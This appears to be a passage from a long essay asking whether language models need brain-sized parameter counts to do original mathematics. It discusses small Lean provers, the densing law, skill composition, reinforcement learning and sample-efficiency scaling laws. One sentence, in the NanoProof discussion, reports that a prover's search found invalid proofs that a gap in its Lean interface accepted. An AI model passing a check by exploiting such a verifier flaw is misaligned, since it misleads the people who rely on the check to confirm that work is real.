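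The language models that solved these problems are unlikely to be as large as a brain. By the rule of thumb of twenty tokens per parameter, a brain-sized model with 10¹⁴ parameters would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens of training text, up to 200 times what OpenAI reports for GPT-5.5. Even if it used only 3% of its parameters for each token, training would take about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 70 times the estimate for Grok 4. A company could train on less text than the rule suggests, so the calculation doesn't rule out a brain-sized model.

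A system of 10,000 agents has no more connections than a single agent, because all the agents share one set of parameters. The additional agents add calculation but no storage. Astra's cheapest solution to problem 74 also cost $47, which is too little to run a large number of agents.

In the contest between models, Astra solved two conjectures and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. This would fit the mildest version of the size argument, that size helps, if Astra were the larger model, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it has more parameters than Sol. The two may also differ in their training data, their practice on checkable problems and how long they can usefully keep working on a proof.

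## Whether small models recombine learned skills or go beyond them

The fourth premise of the size argument is that learned skills fit in a small network but original research doesn't. Small networks have answered open questions by searching for grids and lists of edges, so the premise fails as a general rule. Its defenders can still argue that written proofs are different, because a small language model can only repeat the kinds of steps it has learned. To judge this argument, we need to know how small a network can be and still write proofs, and whether it can combine its skills in ways it has never seen.

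### How small a theorem prover can be

MiniF2F is a set of 488 statements written in Lean, taken from competitions ranging from school level to the International Mathematical Olympiad. Researchers keep 244 for the final test. They usually let a prover make 32 attempts at proving each statement, and count the statement as solved if Lean accepts at least one.

In April 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, whose larger version has 671 billion parameters and solved 82.4% of the test problems. A few months later, *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reported 84.6% from a model with 8 billion parameters. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) then reported 86.1% from a model with 4 billion, or one parameter for every 25,000 synapses in a human brain.

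| Prover | Released | Parameters | Solved with 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 7 billion | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 671 billion | 82.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Summer 2025 | 8 billion | 84.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Summer 2025 | 32 billion | 88.1% |
| Pythagoras-Prover | June 2026 | 4 billion | 86.1% |
| Pythagoras-Prover | June 2026 | 32 billion | 89.8% |

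The larger model did better in each family, so size helps when the training is similar. But about a year of better training made up for a 167-fold difference in parameters. (The difference in calculation is smaller, since DeepSeek's model is a mixture of experts that uses about 37 billion parameters for each token.)

The small provers learned partly from proofs written by larger ones. Lin and colleagues first trained on proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, many of them written by its 671-billion-parameter version. Leang and colleagues in turn used the 32-billion-parameter Goedel prover to write proofs for their first training set. Small networks may therefore only be able to store skills that large ones have discovered.

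*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) trained a prover with 1 billion parameters without using a larger model's proofs. The prover first learned from 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, then from 258,000 steps of human-written proofs. It then attempted to prove about 97,000 statements and learned from its successful attempts. The network suggests a few next steps and estimates how much of the proof remains. Lean carries out each suggestion and returns what is left to prove, and a search program chooses which branch to pursue.

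NanoProof solved 50.8% of the MiniF2F test, with 16 attempts per statement. Training and testing the final version took roughly a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3, not counting earlier experiments. The score is strong for so little computation, but well below those of provers that learned from larger ones, and Kripner and Straka say NanoProof isn't good enough for Olympiad problems. Before the researchers fixed a gap in the software that connects the prover to Lean, its search also found 12 invalid proofs that nobody had taught it and that the software accepted.

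A small prover could also do well on MiniF2F by remembering it, because the test has been public for years. Leang and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite the statements, for example by generalising them or changing the numbers, and kept two variants of each. Every prover they tested did worse on the variants. Goedel-Prover-V2 and Pythagoras-Prover, each with 32 billion parameters, dropped by 4.5 and 4.8 percentage points, while the 4-billion-parameter Pythagoras-Prover dropped by only 2.9. This smaller model had trained on statements altered in much the same way, which gave it an advantage over provers from other groups. Still, the drops are small enough to suggest that these provers mostly don't rely on remembering exact statements.

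Small provers do much worse on harder problems. PutnamBench has 672 problems from the undergraduate Putnam competition. The 32-billion-parameter Pythagoras prover solved 93 of them, with 2,048 attempts at each problem. By the end of September 2026, several systems had reported solving all 672, according to leaderboard figures cited in *Numina Fuse* (2026). One of them uses a model from the DeepSeek V4 family, whose Pro version has 1.6 trillion parameters.

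That gap can't be attributed to size alone, because the best systems also surround the model with software that plans the work. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) describes a system that outlines the proof, then fills in and revises the parts. The system solved 242 of the 244 MiniF2F test problems at the first attempt. Nobody has published a comparison in which a 4-billion-parameter model and a trillion-parameter model get the same planning software, training and amount of computation. Kripner and Straka call it an open question whether a small model with a search can keep up with a large general model at equal compute.

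### The densing law

The number of parameters needed for a given score has fallen in other subjects too. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how fast. They trained a series of small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and used them to predict what score a reference model of any size would get after training on a trillion tokens. They then defined a model's density as

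density = (size of the reference model with the same score) ÷ (the model's own size)

A model with 3 billion parameters that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Among 29 open-weight models tested on general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released about four months after Mistral-7B, matched or beat it with 35% as many parameters.

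Some of the researchers work for ModelBest, which develops the MiniCPM models, and the measure favors small models trained on a lot of text. The reference models are trained on a trillion tokens, while a company may train a small model on many times that. Such a model counts as dense even if its only advantage is more training text.

The trend also can't have continued for long at that speed. If the required size halved every 3.3 months, it would fall by a factor of nearly 2,000 in three years, and a model with 4 million parameters would match Mistral-7B by September 2026. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that model could store less than two megabytes, too little for the general knowledge that one of the five benchmarks tests. Li illustrates the same law with a slower example, in which a 7-billion-parameter model of 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model of 2023 on that benchmark. This tenfold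 reduction in three years means the required size halves about every eleven months.

The number of parameters needed for factual recall has shrunk much less, if at all. If it had followed the densing law, models of a fixed size would have gained about 1.3 percentage points a month on Li's questions about obscure facts. He measured a gain of 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

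A network far smaller than a brain can learn a great deal of mathematical skill, so the first half of the fourth premise is right. But this makes the second half harder to defend. The number of parameters needed for a given skill has fallen by a factor of ten or more within a few years, mainly because people learned to train networks better. A 2023 estimate of the number needed to prove Olympiad statements would have been much too high, and an estimate for original research could be too high for the same reason.

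### Combinations that no one has shown the model

Suppose a writer or mathematician can draw on 1,000 basic skills, such as proof by induction or explanation by analogy. The number of different sets of five is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 × 10¹²

GPT-3's training text would fill about 3 billion passages of 100 tokens. Even if each passage used a different set of five skills, the text would cover only one set in 2,750. A model that can handle most randomly chosen sets must therefore combine skills in ways it has never seen.

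Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, offered a mathematical explanation of how learning to predict text could produce the ability to combine skills. They assume that each passage draws on a random mixture of skills, so a model can't predict most passages well and still be bad at most combinations. In a simplified calculation, a model that gets each skill right 98% of the time, independently of the others, gets ten right together 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). If its error rate on each skill falls from 2% to 1%, it gets twenty right together about as often (0.99²⁰). Arora and Goyal similarly conclude, from more careful assumptions, that halving a model's avoidable prediction error doubles the number of skills it can combine equally well.

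By the scaling laws of the time, halving that error takes roughly ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text. A hundredfold increase in both, from a trillion parameters to 10¹⁴, would let a model combine about four times as many skills. This supports the mildest version of the size argument, that size explains part of the weakness of current networks. It doesn't support a threshold, since the theory predicts no jump at the number of synapses in a brain. The theory also describes average performance over random mixtures of skills, and real text doesn't mix skills at random. In mathematics, most random sets of five techniques have no sensible use together.

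Later in 2023 Dingli Yu, Arora, Goyal and others tested models with Skill-Mix. A program picks a topic, such as gardening, and several skills from a list of about a hundred, such as metaphor or the red herring. The model must write a few sentences on the topic that use all the chosen skills. Small open models did badly when asked to combine about three skills, while GPT-4 often managed five. The researchers calculated that GPT-4 could not have seen most of those combinations in training.

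Even then, size didn't fully explain the results. Falcon-180B did worse than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, although Falcon ranked higher on a popular leaderboard. In 2024 some of the same researchers trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on GPT-4 texts that combined up to three skills. The models then got better at combining four and five skills, which the training texts hadn't shown. So a small model's limit on this test depended partly on its training. Both results are old, and GPT-4 was one of the judges of its own and other models' texts, which weakens the test. Combining skills in a paragraph is also much easier than combining them in a proof, because a single wrong step invalidates the proof.

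### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Language models get much of their mathematical skill from reinforcement learning, the training stage in which they make many attempts and a verifier picks out the good ones. The model before this stage is called the base model. If reinforcement learning only makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent, the range of proofs a model can find depends on what it learned from human text.

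Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. In a hypothetical set of ten problems, a base model has a 10% chance of solving each one per attempt, while a trained model always solves six and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves one on average and the trained model solves six. With 64 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve all ten (its chance of missing a given problem is 0.9⁶⁴, or about one in 850), while the trained model still solves six.

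The researchers found this pattern in real models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the success rate with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as training continued, while the rate with 256 attempts fell.

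A base model can reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest school problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt contained a valid argument. They also found that, on two competition problems, the base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as the solutions it tended to write. Two problems are too few to show that this holds for mathematics in general.

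Lin and colleagues saw a similar loss of variety while training their theorem prover, even though Lean checks its proofs and rejects lucky guesses. Late in training, the prover's success rate rose with one attempt per theorem but fell with 32. They reduced this effect by averaging the new parameters with the old ones.

A base model that correctly solves a competition problem it hasn't seen may already be combining its skills in a new way. Yue and colleagues compared a model before and after one stage of training, but they didn't compare its solutions with the text it had learned from. Their results therefore can't show whether those solutions were original, and they don't justify concluding that these models only repeat what people wrote.

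Pass@k also can't distinguish a new ability from a rare one that training has made common. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, a base model would eventually write any proof by chance. If training raised the chance of a certain proof from one in a trillion to one in a hundred, one could say that the base model could already write it, but that wouldn't matter to anyone who wanted the proof.

In May 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia answered with ProRL, which extended reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the base model failed however many attempts it made. The improvement was largest where the base model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, though, the trained model did worse than the base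 model when both had many attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' study. Long training on varied tasks can apparently widen the range of problems a model can solve, but the evidence is weaker for competition mathematics than for puzzles.

Another reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), reports gains whether the model gets one attempt at a problem or 256. The training used a teacher's guidance on problems at or beyond the limit of the model's ability. Yue and colleagues had already found that a small model can solve a wider range of problems after learning from a stronger model's solutions. Both results show that a small model can learn methods it lacked, so its size wasn't what kept it from using them. Neither shows that a small model can find new methods by itself, because the new methods came from the teacher.

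### Experiments with made-up skills

Experimenters can control what a model has seen if they invent the skills themselves. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught made-up operations on strings of letters to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. One operation might reverse a string and another might double each letter, so doing both turns "cat" into "ttaacc". The model first learned the operations separately. After reinforcement learning on problems that needed two in a row, it could also do pairs it hadn't practised and longer chains. Practice on single operations didn't have this effect. This is good evidence that a small model can learn to combine skills, which is itself a new skill. The operations were simple, though, and each problem specified which ones to use and in what order.

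*Select and Improve* (2026) notes that its own results are in tension with this. In that experiment, a model had to do a chain of small calculations, using each result in the next. Reinforcement learning improved its performance on chains of three to five calculations, but only if its earlier training had included some chains of two. Without them, it made no progress, even though it could do each calculation separately. One possible explanation is that the verifier can only reward successes, so there is nothing to reinforce if a model never gets a chain right. Yuan's model may have got a few pairs right from the start.

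*OMEGA* (2025) reported less encouraging results. Models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but usually failed on problems that needed both. On problems that required a different strategy from the one they had practised, their accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. The models dated from mid-2025, and language models have since solved open problems that specialists had tried. Still, the results show that a model can do well on familiar problems without being able to find a new approach.

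The difficulty also depends on how the skills fit together. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7, a player can make 29 as (2 × 7) + (3 × 5), where the two halves can be worked out separately. In 7 × (5 − (3 − 2)) = 28, the multiplication depends on the result of everything to its right. After reinforcement learning, models could solve games with more numbers and with expression shapes that weren't in their training. They learned the evenly split shapes first and remained unreliable on nested ones like the second example. A plausible reason is that a model writes from left to right, so it has to write the 7 before it has worked out the rest. Long proofs often require this sort of planning ahead.

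One study of combined problems tested several sizes of model. In *Composition-RL* (2026), researchers joined existing mathematics problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. They trained some models on two-part problems and tested them on three-part ones:

| Parameters | Score without two-part training | Score with two-part training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
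| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

The 4-billion-parameter model with the right practice beat the 30-billion-parameter model without it. Practice on two-part problems also narrowed the gap between the lowest and highest scores from 30 points to 11. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills helps less with combined tasks. It recommends training on problems with many linked steps, such as whole proofs.

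All of these researchers decided in advance which skills a model would need, so their experiments can show whether a model combines skills it has learned, but not whether it would ever invent one it lacks.

### Whether recombination is enough for original mathematics

Mathematicians disagree about how much of their work is recombination. Henri Poincaré argued in 1908 that anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical objects, and that nearly all of them are worthless. For him, discovery meant picking out the few useful ones, especially those that connect facts people had thought unrelated. In the 1990s, Gian-Carlo Rota recalled hearing an older colleague dismiss Paul Erdős's work as a few tricks used over and over. Rota later read David Hilbert's famous papers on algebra closely and found that Hilbert had also relied on a few tricks.

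On this view, a small network that recombines skills could do a lot of real mathematics. If a person had found GPT-6 Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, nobody would have called it unoriginal just because its tools were familiar.

Other mathematics seems to need more than recombining learned skills. In 1949 André Weil made several conjectures about how many solutions certain equations have in finite number systems. He saw that they would mostly follow from a tool like cohomology, which topologists use to describe the holes in a shape, but no such tool existed for these number systems. Alexander Grothendieck and his colleagues spent years building one, and rewrote the foundations of algebraic geometry to do it. Pierre Deligne completed the proof in 1974. Solving the problem took new definitions that produced results only much later, and mathematicians now use them far beyond the original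 question.

Tim Gowers wrote in 2000 that mathematicians fall roughly into two cultures, one more interested in solving problems and the other in building theories. Most of what language models have visibly done so far is problem solving. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs may contain new concepts, but mathematicians don't yet understand the proofs well enough to tell.

The disagreement depends partly on what counts as recombination. Every Lean proof combines a small number of logical rules, and so does Deligne's proof if written out in full. If combining logical rules counts, all mathematics is recombination, and it isn't a limitation particular to language models. If recombination only means joining methods that already have names, then Grothendieck did something else, and it makes sense to ask whether a network could do it too.

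A new concept can make a proof much easier to find, but the concept itself is hard to find. In the earlier example of a 30-step proof with ten valid steps at each point, a blind search faces 10³⁰ routes. Suppose a new concept combines a useful sequence of five steps into one, and the proof uses that sequence six times. With the concept as an eleventh option, the proof takes only six steps and there are 11⁶ routes, or fewer than two million. But there are 10⁵ possible sequences of five steps, and a searcher can't tell which one is useful until somebody has used it to finish a proof, or several.

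Reinforcement learning, as companies now do it, is poorly suited to developing new concepts, because a verifier rewards a finished proof at once but gives no reward for a definition that would make ten later proofs easier. A larger network might be better at guessing which definitions are promising, but it would lack the same feedback. The obstacle could therefore be the training method, and adding parameters alone might not remove it.

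### Proving a statement and choosing one

MiniF2F and PutnamBench, like *FrontierMath Erdős*, don't test whether a model can come up with good statements, so a model could score highly on all three without any mathematical taste.

Very small programs have proposed statements that people wanted to prove. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote the program Graffiti, which compared properties of stored graphs and proposed inequalities that held for all of those graphs. One conjecture was that in any connected graph the average distance between two vertices is at most the size of the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. Fan Chung proved it in 1988. Graffiti had no learned parameters, but Fajtlowicz had chosen the properties and the form of the conjectures, and mathematicians picked the conjectures they liked.

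Douglas Lenat's program AM went further in 1976. It started from about a hundred elementary concepts, made new ones by modifying and combining them, and used rules of thumb to pick the ones that looked interesting. It arrived at prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but then stopped producing good ideas. Lenat and John Seely Brown later concluded that it had succeeded largely because small changes to programs in its language, Lisp, often happened to produce meaningful mathematics. AM could easily make new concepts, but outside the mathematics where this worked, it had no way to identify the ones worth keeping.

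Language models pick up much more about what mathematicians find interesting, because they are trained on so much mathematics. PatternMiner's agent proposed its own conjectures, though within broad problems that people had set. In a more informative test, researchers would collect conjectures in the same field from models and mathematicians, remove the names, and let specialists choose which to work on. The number of theorems each set of conjectures led to over the next few years would be better evidence than an immediate rating of how interesting the conjectures sound. Researchers could also train a model only on mathematics from before a certain date and check whether it proposes any of the questions that later became important.

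To test the size argument, researchers would have to repeat this with models that differ in little besides size. None of the studies described here has done so. Larger provers are clearly better at finding proofs than smaller ones with similar training, but nobody knows whether size helps as much with choosing a question.

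## Whether more parameters would let models learn from less data

Researchers often have few examples to work from. A mathematician taking up a new question may have three related papers and a dozen worked cases, while a language model usually learns a skill from thousands of examples. A defender of the size argument can accept that small networks have answered open questions by search and still argue that people need their extra connections to learn so much from so few examples.

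This argument is about sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Larger networks learn more from each example, and the brain is very large for the amount of data it receives. A network may therefore need roughly as many connections as the brain to work well where examples are scarce.

### Synapses per word

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that people hear and read roughly 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on at least 50,000 times as many tokens. The brain has at least 500,000 synapses for each of those 200 million words, while GPT-3 had about 0.6 parameters per training token. Small models built to be cheap to run have even fewer parameters per token. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions models trained on 2,000 tokens per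 parameter, or 0.0005 parameters per token.

People learn from their senses as well as from words. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated from recordings of guinea-pig retinas that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over twenty years of waking hours, that comes to 4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 40 per synapse, so by this count the brain has few synapses for the amount of data it receives. But Gwern considers the raw number of bits meaningless because so much of what people see is repetitive. Patel estimates that a childhood, including sensory input, amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, the brain would have 1,000 synapses per token, well over a thousand times GPT-3's ratio of parameters to tokens.

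Patel doubts that sensory data matters much for intelligence, because people who can't see or hear have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million words. He cites no studies, but there are well-known examples of blind mathematicians. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox at about age one and became Lucasian Professor at Cambridge in 1711. Bernard Morin, blind from age six, worked out a way to turn a sphere inside out without tearing or creasing it. Blind people still learn from touch, hearing and movement, so these cases don't show that words are enough. Early language seems to matter, since deaf children who aren't exposed to a sign language in their first years often have lasting difficulties.

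The other half of the argument, that larger networks learn more from each example, is well established for the sizes that people have trained. A larger model's error falls more steeply as it processes more text. Companies don't train the largest model they can, because a larger model takes more computation to train on each token. Gwern points out that nobody knows at what size the advantage stops. He also notes that if larger networks need less experience, then apes, elephants and whales should grow up quickly, but they have some of the longest childhoods.

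### Gwern's proposal for a very large network

Gwern's theory, that a very large network might memorise little but generalise well, draws on a phenomenon called grokking. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small transformer on half of all possible division problems modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. Within 1,000 training steps, the network had memorised the answers to those problems, but it still failed on the other half. After nearly a million steps, it could solve those too, because it had found a general rule.

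A landscape can illustrate how this could happen. Each point is a possible setting of all the parameters, and its height is the error on the training data. Settings that memorise answers lie in narrow pits, since small changes to the parameters would spoil them, while settings that follow a general rule lie in broad valleys, since many similar settings express the same rule. Ordinary training takes small steps and settles in the nearest pit. With a high learning rate, which means large changes to the parameters at each step, the network keeps jumping out of narrow pits until it lands in a valley wide enough to hold it, a process Gwern calls catapulting.

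A network with few parameters may have to cross a high ridge to get from the pit to the valley, while one with many more can take a route around it. Gwern therefore proposes a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, trained on only about 100 million words chosen for their variety. At the larger size, it would have a million parameters per word, about twice the brain's ratio. Training would use a learning rate that rises and falls in cycles, along with strong regularisation, meaning methods that discourage memorising. One such method, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which makes exact answers harder to store.

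Some of Gwern's evidence comes from people with extraordinary memories. Kim Peek memorised books that his parents read to him before he was two, but as an adult he couldn't explain many common proverbs. Gwern also cites John von Neumann, who could recite whole pages from memory and whose friend Eugene Wigner thought his work was not truly original. Von Neumann is a strange example, because he founded the study of the operator algebras now named after him and did much to create game theory. Anecdotes like these can't establish that memory gets in the way of originality.

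Grokking is better evidence, but it doesn't show that a network has to be huge. Power's transformer had about 400,000 parameters, which was large for its data, at roughly 85 per training problem, but tiny compared with almost any brain. With well-chosen regularisation, some networks also learn general rules smoothly, without memorising everything first.

Gwern rates his proposal as "unlikely" and suggests a cheap test. Researchers would set aside the hardest arithmetic problems, perhaps one in a thousand, and train models of several sizes in the usual way and in his. They would compare how fast the error on the hard problems falls as training increases. His method could do worse at every size they tried and still be promising if its error fell faster, since it would eventually overtake the usual method. This makes the idea hard to refute, because a failed run might only mean, as he acknowledges,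 that the researchers stopped too early or chose the wrong settings. Models have become much better at arithmetic since he drafted the essay in 2024, so the test would now need harder problems.

Even if the proposal works, it is not enough to support the size argument. Gwern expects that engineers could shrink the network a great deal once it had found the general rules. He also suggests that a small image classifier might become hard to fool if its training happened to reach the right kind of solution. Size would then help training find a good solution, but the finished network could work without most of its parameters.

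### What infinitely many parameters would save

Patel doesn't think that language models would learn as efficiently as people if they had as many parameters as the brain has synapses. His argument uses a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its parameter count and its amount of training data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one to a large set of training runs:

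L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. The formula is usually named after Chinchilla, a model the team trained.

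Training compute is proportional to N × D. If a company makes a model 1% larger and trains it on 1% less text, the cost stays about the same. The parameter term then falls by about a% and the data term rises by about b%. At the best balance for a given budget, these changes cancel out:

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

The parameter term is therefore b/a times the data term. Hoffmann's team found a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, so this ratio is 0.82.

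Now suppose the model has infinitely many parameters. Its parameter term disappears, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old size without raising the total loss. Since the data term is B/Dᵇ, the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 and got a = 0.35 and b = 0.37, which gives a data saving of about a factor of 7. Patel rounds this to 10. He thinks people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than current models, so he concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

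A brain-sized model would reduce the amount of data needed by even less. If today's largest models have about 5 trillion parameters, as Patel assumes, a model with 100 trillion is only twenty times as large. By the same formula, it would need about 4.5 times less data.

The factor of 8.5 applies only to a model that starts at the best balance of parameters and data. A small model trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter has had about 100 times as much text as the rule of thumb recommends, so most of its avoidable loss comes from having too few parameters. For such a model, the formula gives a factor of about 140, which is still far smaller than the gap of 50,000.

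A more basic problem with the comparison is that Patel's calculation holds the loss constant, but the human advantage is in skills such as reasoning and driving. People are poor at guessing the exact next token, and Gwern notes that even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, seems to be better at it. We can't use a formula for this kind of prediction to work out how much data a network would need to reason as well as a person. Skills might improve faster or more slowly than the loss as a network grows.

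### Experiments with scarce text

Gwern has replied that Chinchilla's formula puts only a loose lower bound on how efficiently networks could learn. Hoffmann's team wanted the best model for a given amount of compute, and text was plentiful, so they had no need to get the most out of each example. Text is now becoming scarcer relative to compute. According to Kim and colleagues, companies increase the compute they use for this kind of training about fourfold each year, while the amount of text on the web grows by only 3%.

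Models can be trained with less text if the text is repeated. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes through the same text were almost as good as new text. With many more passes, a network starts to memorise the text and its predictions on unfamiliar text get worse, which researchers call overfitting. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that larger models overfit faster, but strong weight decay reduces the overfitting by about 70%.

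Kim and colleagues gave models only 200 million tokens of web text, about as many words as Patel thinks a person encounters before adulthood. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Chinchilla's formula can't produce this result, because it assumes that more parameters always help, and by the same amount no matter how little text there is. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, propose a formula for scarce data in which the effect of model size depends on the amount of text.

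Kim and colleagues then tuned the weight decay for each size, and the best settings for the largest models were about 30 times the usual value. With this tuning, larger models again did better, and the loss fell quickly towards a limit of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model with the usual settings. A loss of 3.75 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 2.4%, and a loss of 3.43 means about 3.2%. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the usual method would with 2.09 times as much text. The researchers' fitted curve implies that infinitely many parameters would raise this only to 2.29 times.

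That result counts against the idea that size alone explains human learning. The model had 7 parameters per token, compared with the brain's 500,000 synapses per word, but it already had most of the possible benefit from size under this method. However, the curve comes from only four model sizes, and it can't rule out a better result from a very different method such as Gwern's.

Kim and colleagues got a larger improvement from an ensemble, training several networks separately from different random starting values and combining their predictions. Each network may pick up different patterns in the same text. Together, three networks with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single network of any size. Performance depended on both the total number of parameters and how they were divided among networks.

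These are the main measured savings:

| Method | Total parameters | Training text | Text needed by the comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, one model | 1.4 billion | 200 million tokens | 2.09 times as much |
| Kim and colleagues, five models | 7 billion | 200 million tokens | 3.75 times as much |
| Kim and colleagues, estimated limit | Unlimited | 200 million tokens | 5.17 times as much |
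| Kim and colleagues, eight models with further training on mathematics | About 24 billion | 4 billion extra tokens | 17.5 times as much |

The first three rows use a demanding comparison, because the usual method could also use repeated text and the best model size. The last row uses a weaker one. The ensemble of eight models averaged 40.6% on three sets of mostly school-level problems, against 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens, but the researchers had tuned their own models' training, while the comparison model used another team's settings. Smaller batches and repeated text alone raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 35.8%.

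The largest reported saving for a model trained from scratch is tenfold, from Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), though this is the group's own figure. An ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, or 180 per training token, learned as much from 100 million tokens as an ordinary model learns from a billion.

None of these gains comes close to a factor of 50,000. Even multiplying Patel's 8.5 by Kim and colleagues' 5.17, which would count part of the same gain twice, gives only 44. But these methods are recent, and the experiments used small models. The experiments show that Patel's limit isn't fixed, but they don't show that scaling can close the gap.

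Some of the savings also don't require a large final model. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble with 2.4 billion parameters to generate text, then trained a single network with 300 million on a mixture of that text and the original. The smaller network kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and beat the estimated limit for a single network trained on the original text alone. More surprisingly, a 300-million-parameter network trained on text generated by another network of the same size roughly matched that limit. No large network was involved at any stage in that case, so better training had about the same effect as adding parameters.

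Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that smaller batches also help. A batch is the group of examples a training program processes before each change to the parameters. Smaller batches make these changes noisier, which seems to discourage memorising. With smaller batches and a few other adjustments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters kept improving for 32 passes through a billion tokens, and a model with 153 million kept improving for 240. This fits Gwern's idea that noise during training helps a network generalise, although Min didn't test the much larger networks or the cycles of learning rates that Gwern suggested.

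Small batches make training slow because each one can start only after the previous one finishes. Min estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens of text might need more than 20 years to get close to its best result. Gwern also expects his very large network to need long training that is hard to split across many chips, and he suggests this may be a reason for long childhoods. If that is right, large brains could learn a lot from each experience and still take many years to mature.

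### What people know before they start

Comparisons between people and models often leave out what the person already knows. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but has already spent some 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues removed that advantage in a simple video game by disguising the ladders, monsters and other objects so that players couldn't guess what they did. Players of the original game finished in less than two minutes, while players of the disguised version needed more than twenty. The disguises didn't slow a learning program in the same way, because it had no prior knowledge of objects such as ladders.

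Evolution provides some knowledge before birth, but Patel argues against treating it as the brain's early training, because the genome is too small to hold the results. At two bits per letter, 3 billion letters of DNA can store 6 × 10⁹ bits, or one bit for every 17,000 synapses, so the genome can't specify the strength of each synapse. He thinks evolution instead found good settings and goals for the learning process.

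A short rule can still save a great deal of data. For example, a few lines of code can make a convolutional network look for the same patterns everywhere in an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each position. Evolution may have given the brain many such rules. If so, people learn quickly partly because their brains start with useful assumptions, and adding parameters to a language model wouldn't supply those assumptions.

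Patel's better argument is about learning after the early training. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, but companies still pay large numbers of experts to write examples of each skill they want a trained model to have. A head start can't explain this difference, because a model that has finished its early training has one too.

But a trained model can also learn from the text in front of it, without any change to its parameters. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested this in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023) with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. Google reported in 2024 that its Gemini 1.5 model, given a grammar book and a few other materials, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Gwern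 takes results like this as a sign that networks and people learn about equally well from small amounts of data when the comparison is fair. This kind of learning matters a lot for mathematics, because a model that can read an unfamiliar definition once and then prove things about it doesn't need thousands of examples of that definition. However, the model retains what it learns this way only while the text is in front of it.

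### A different way of learning

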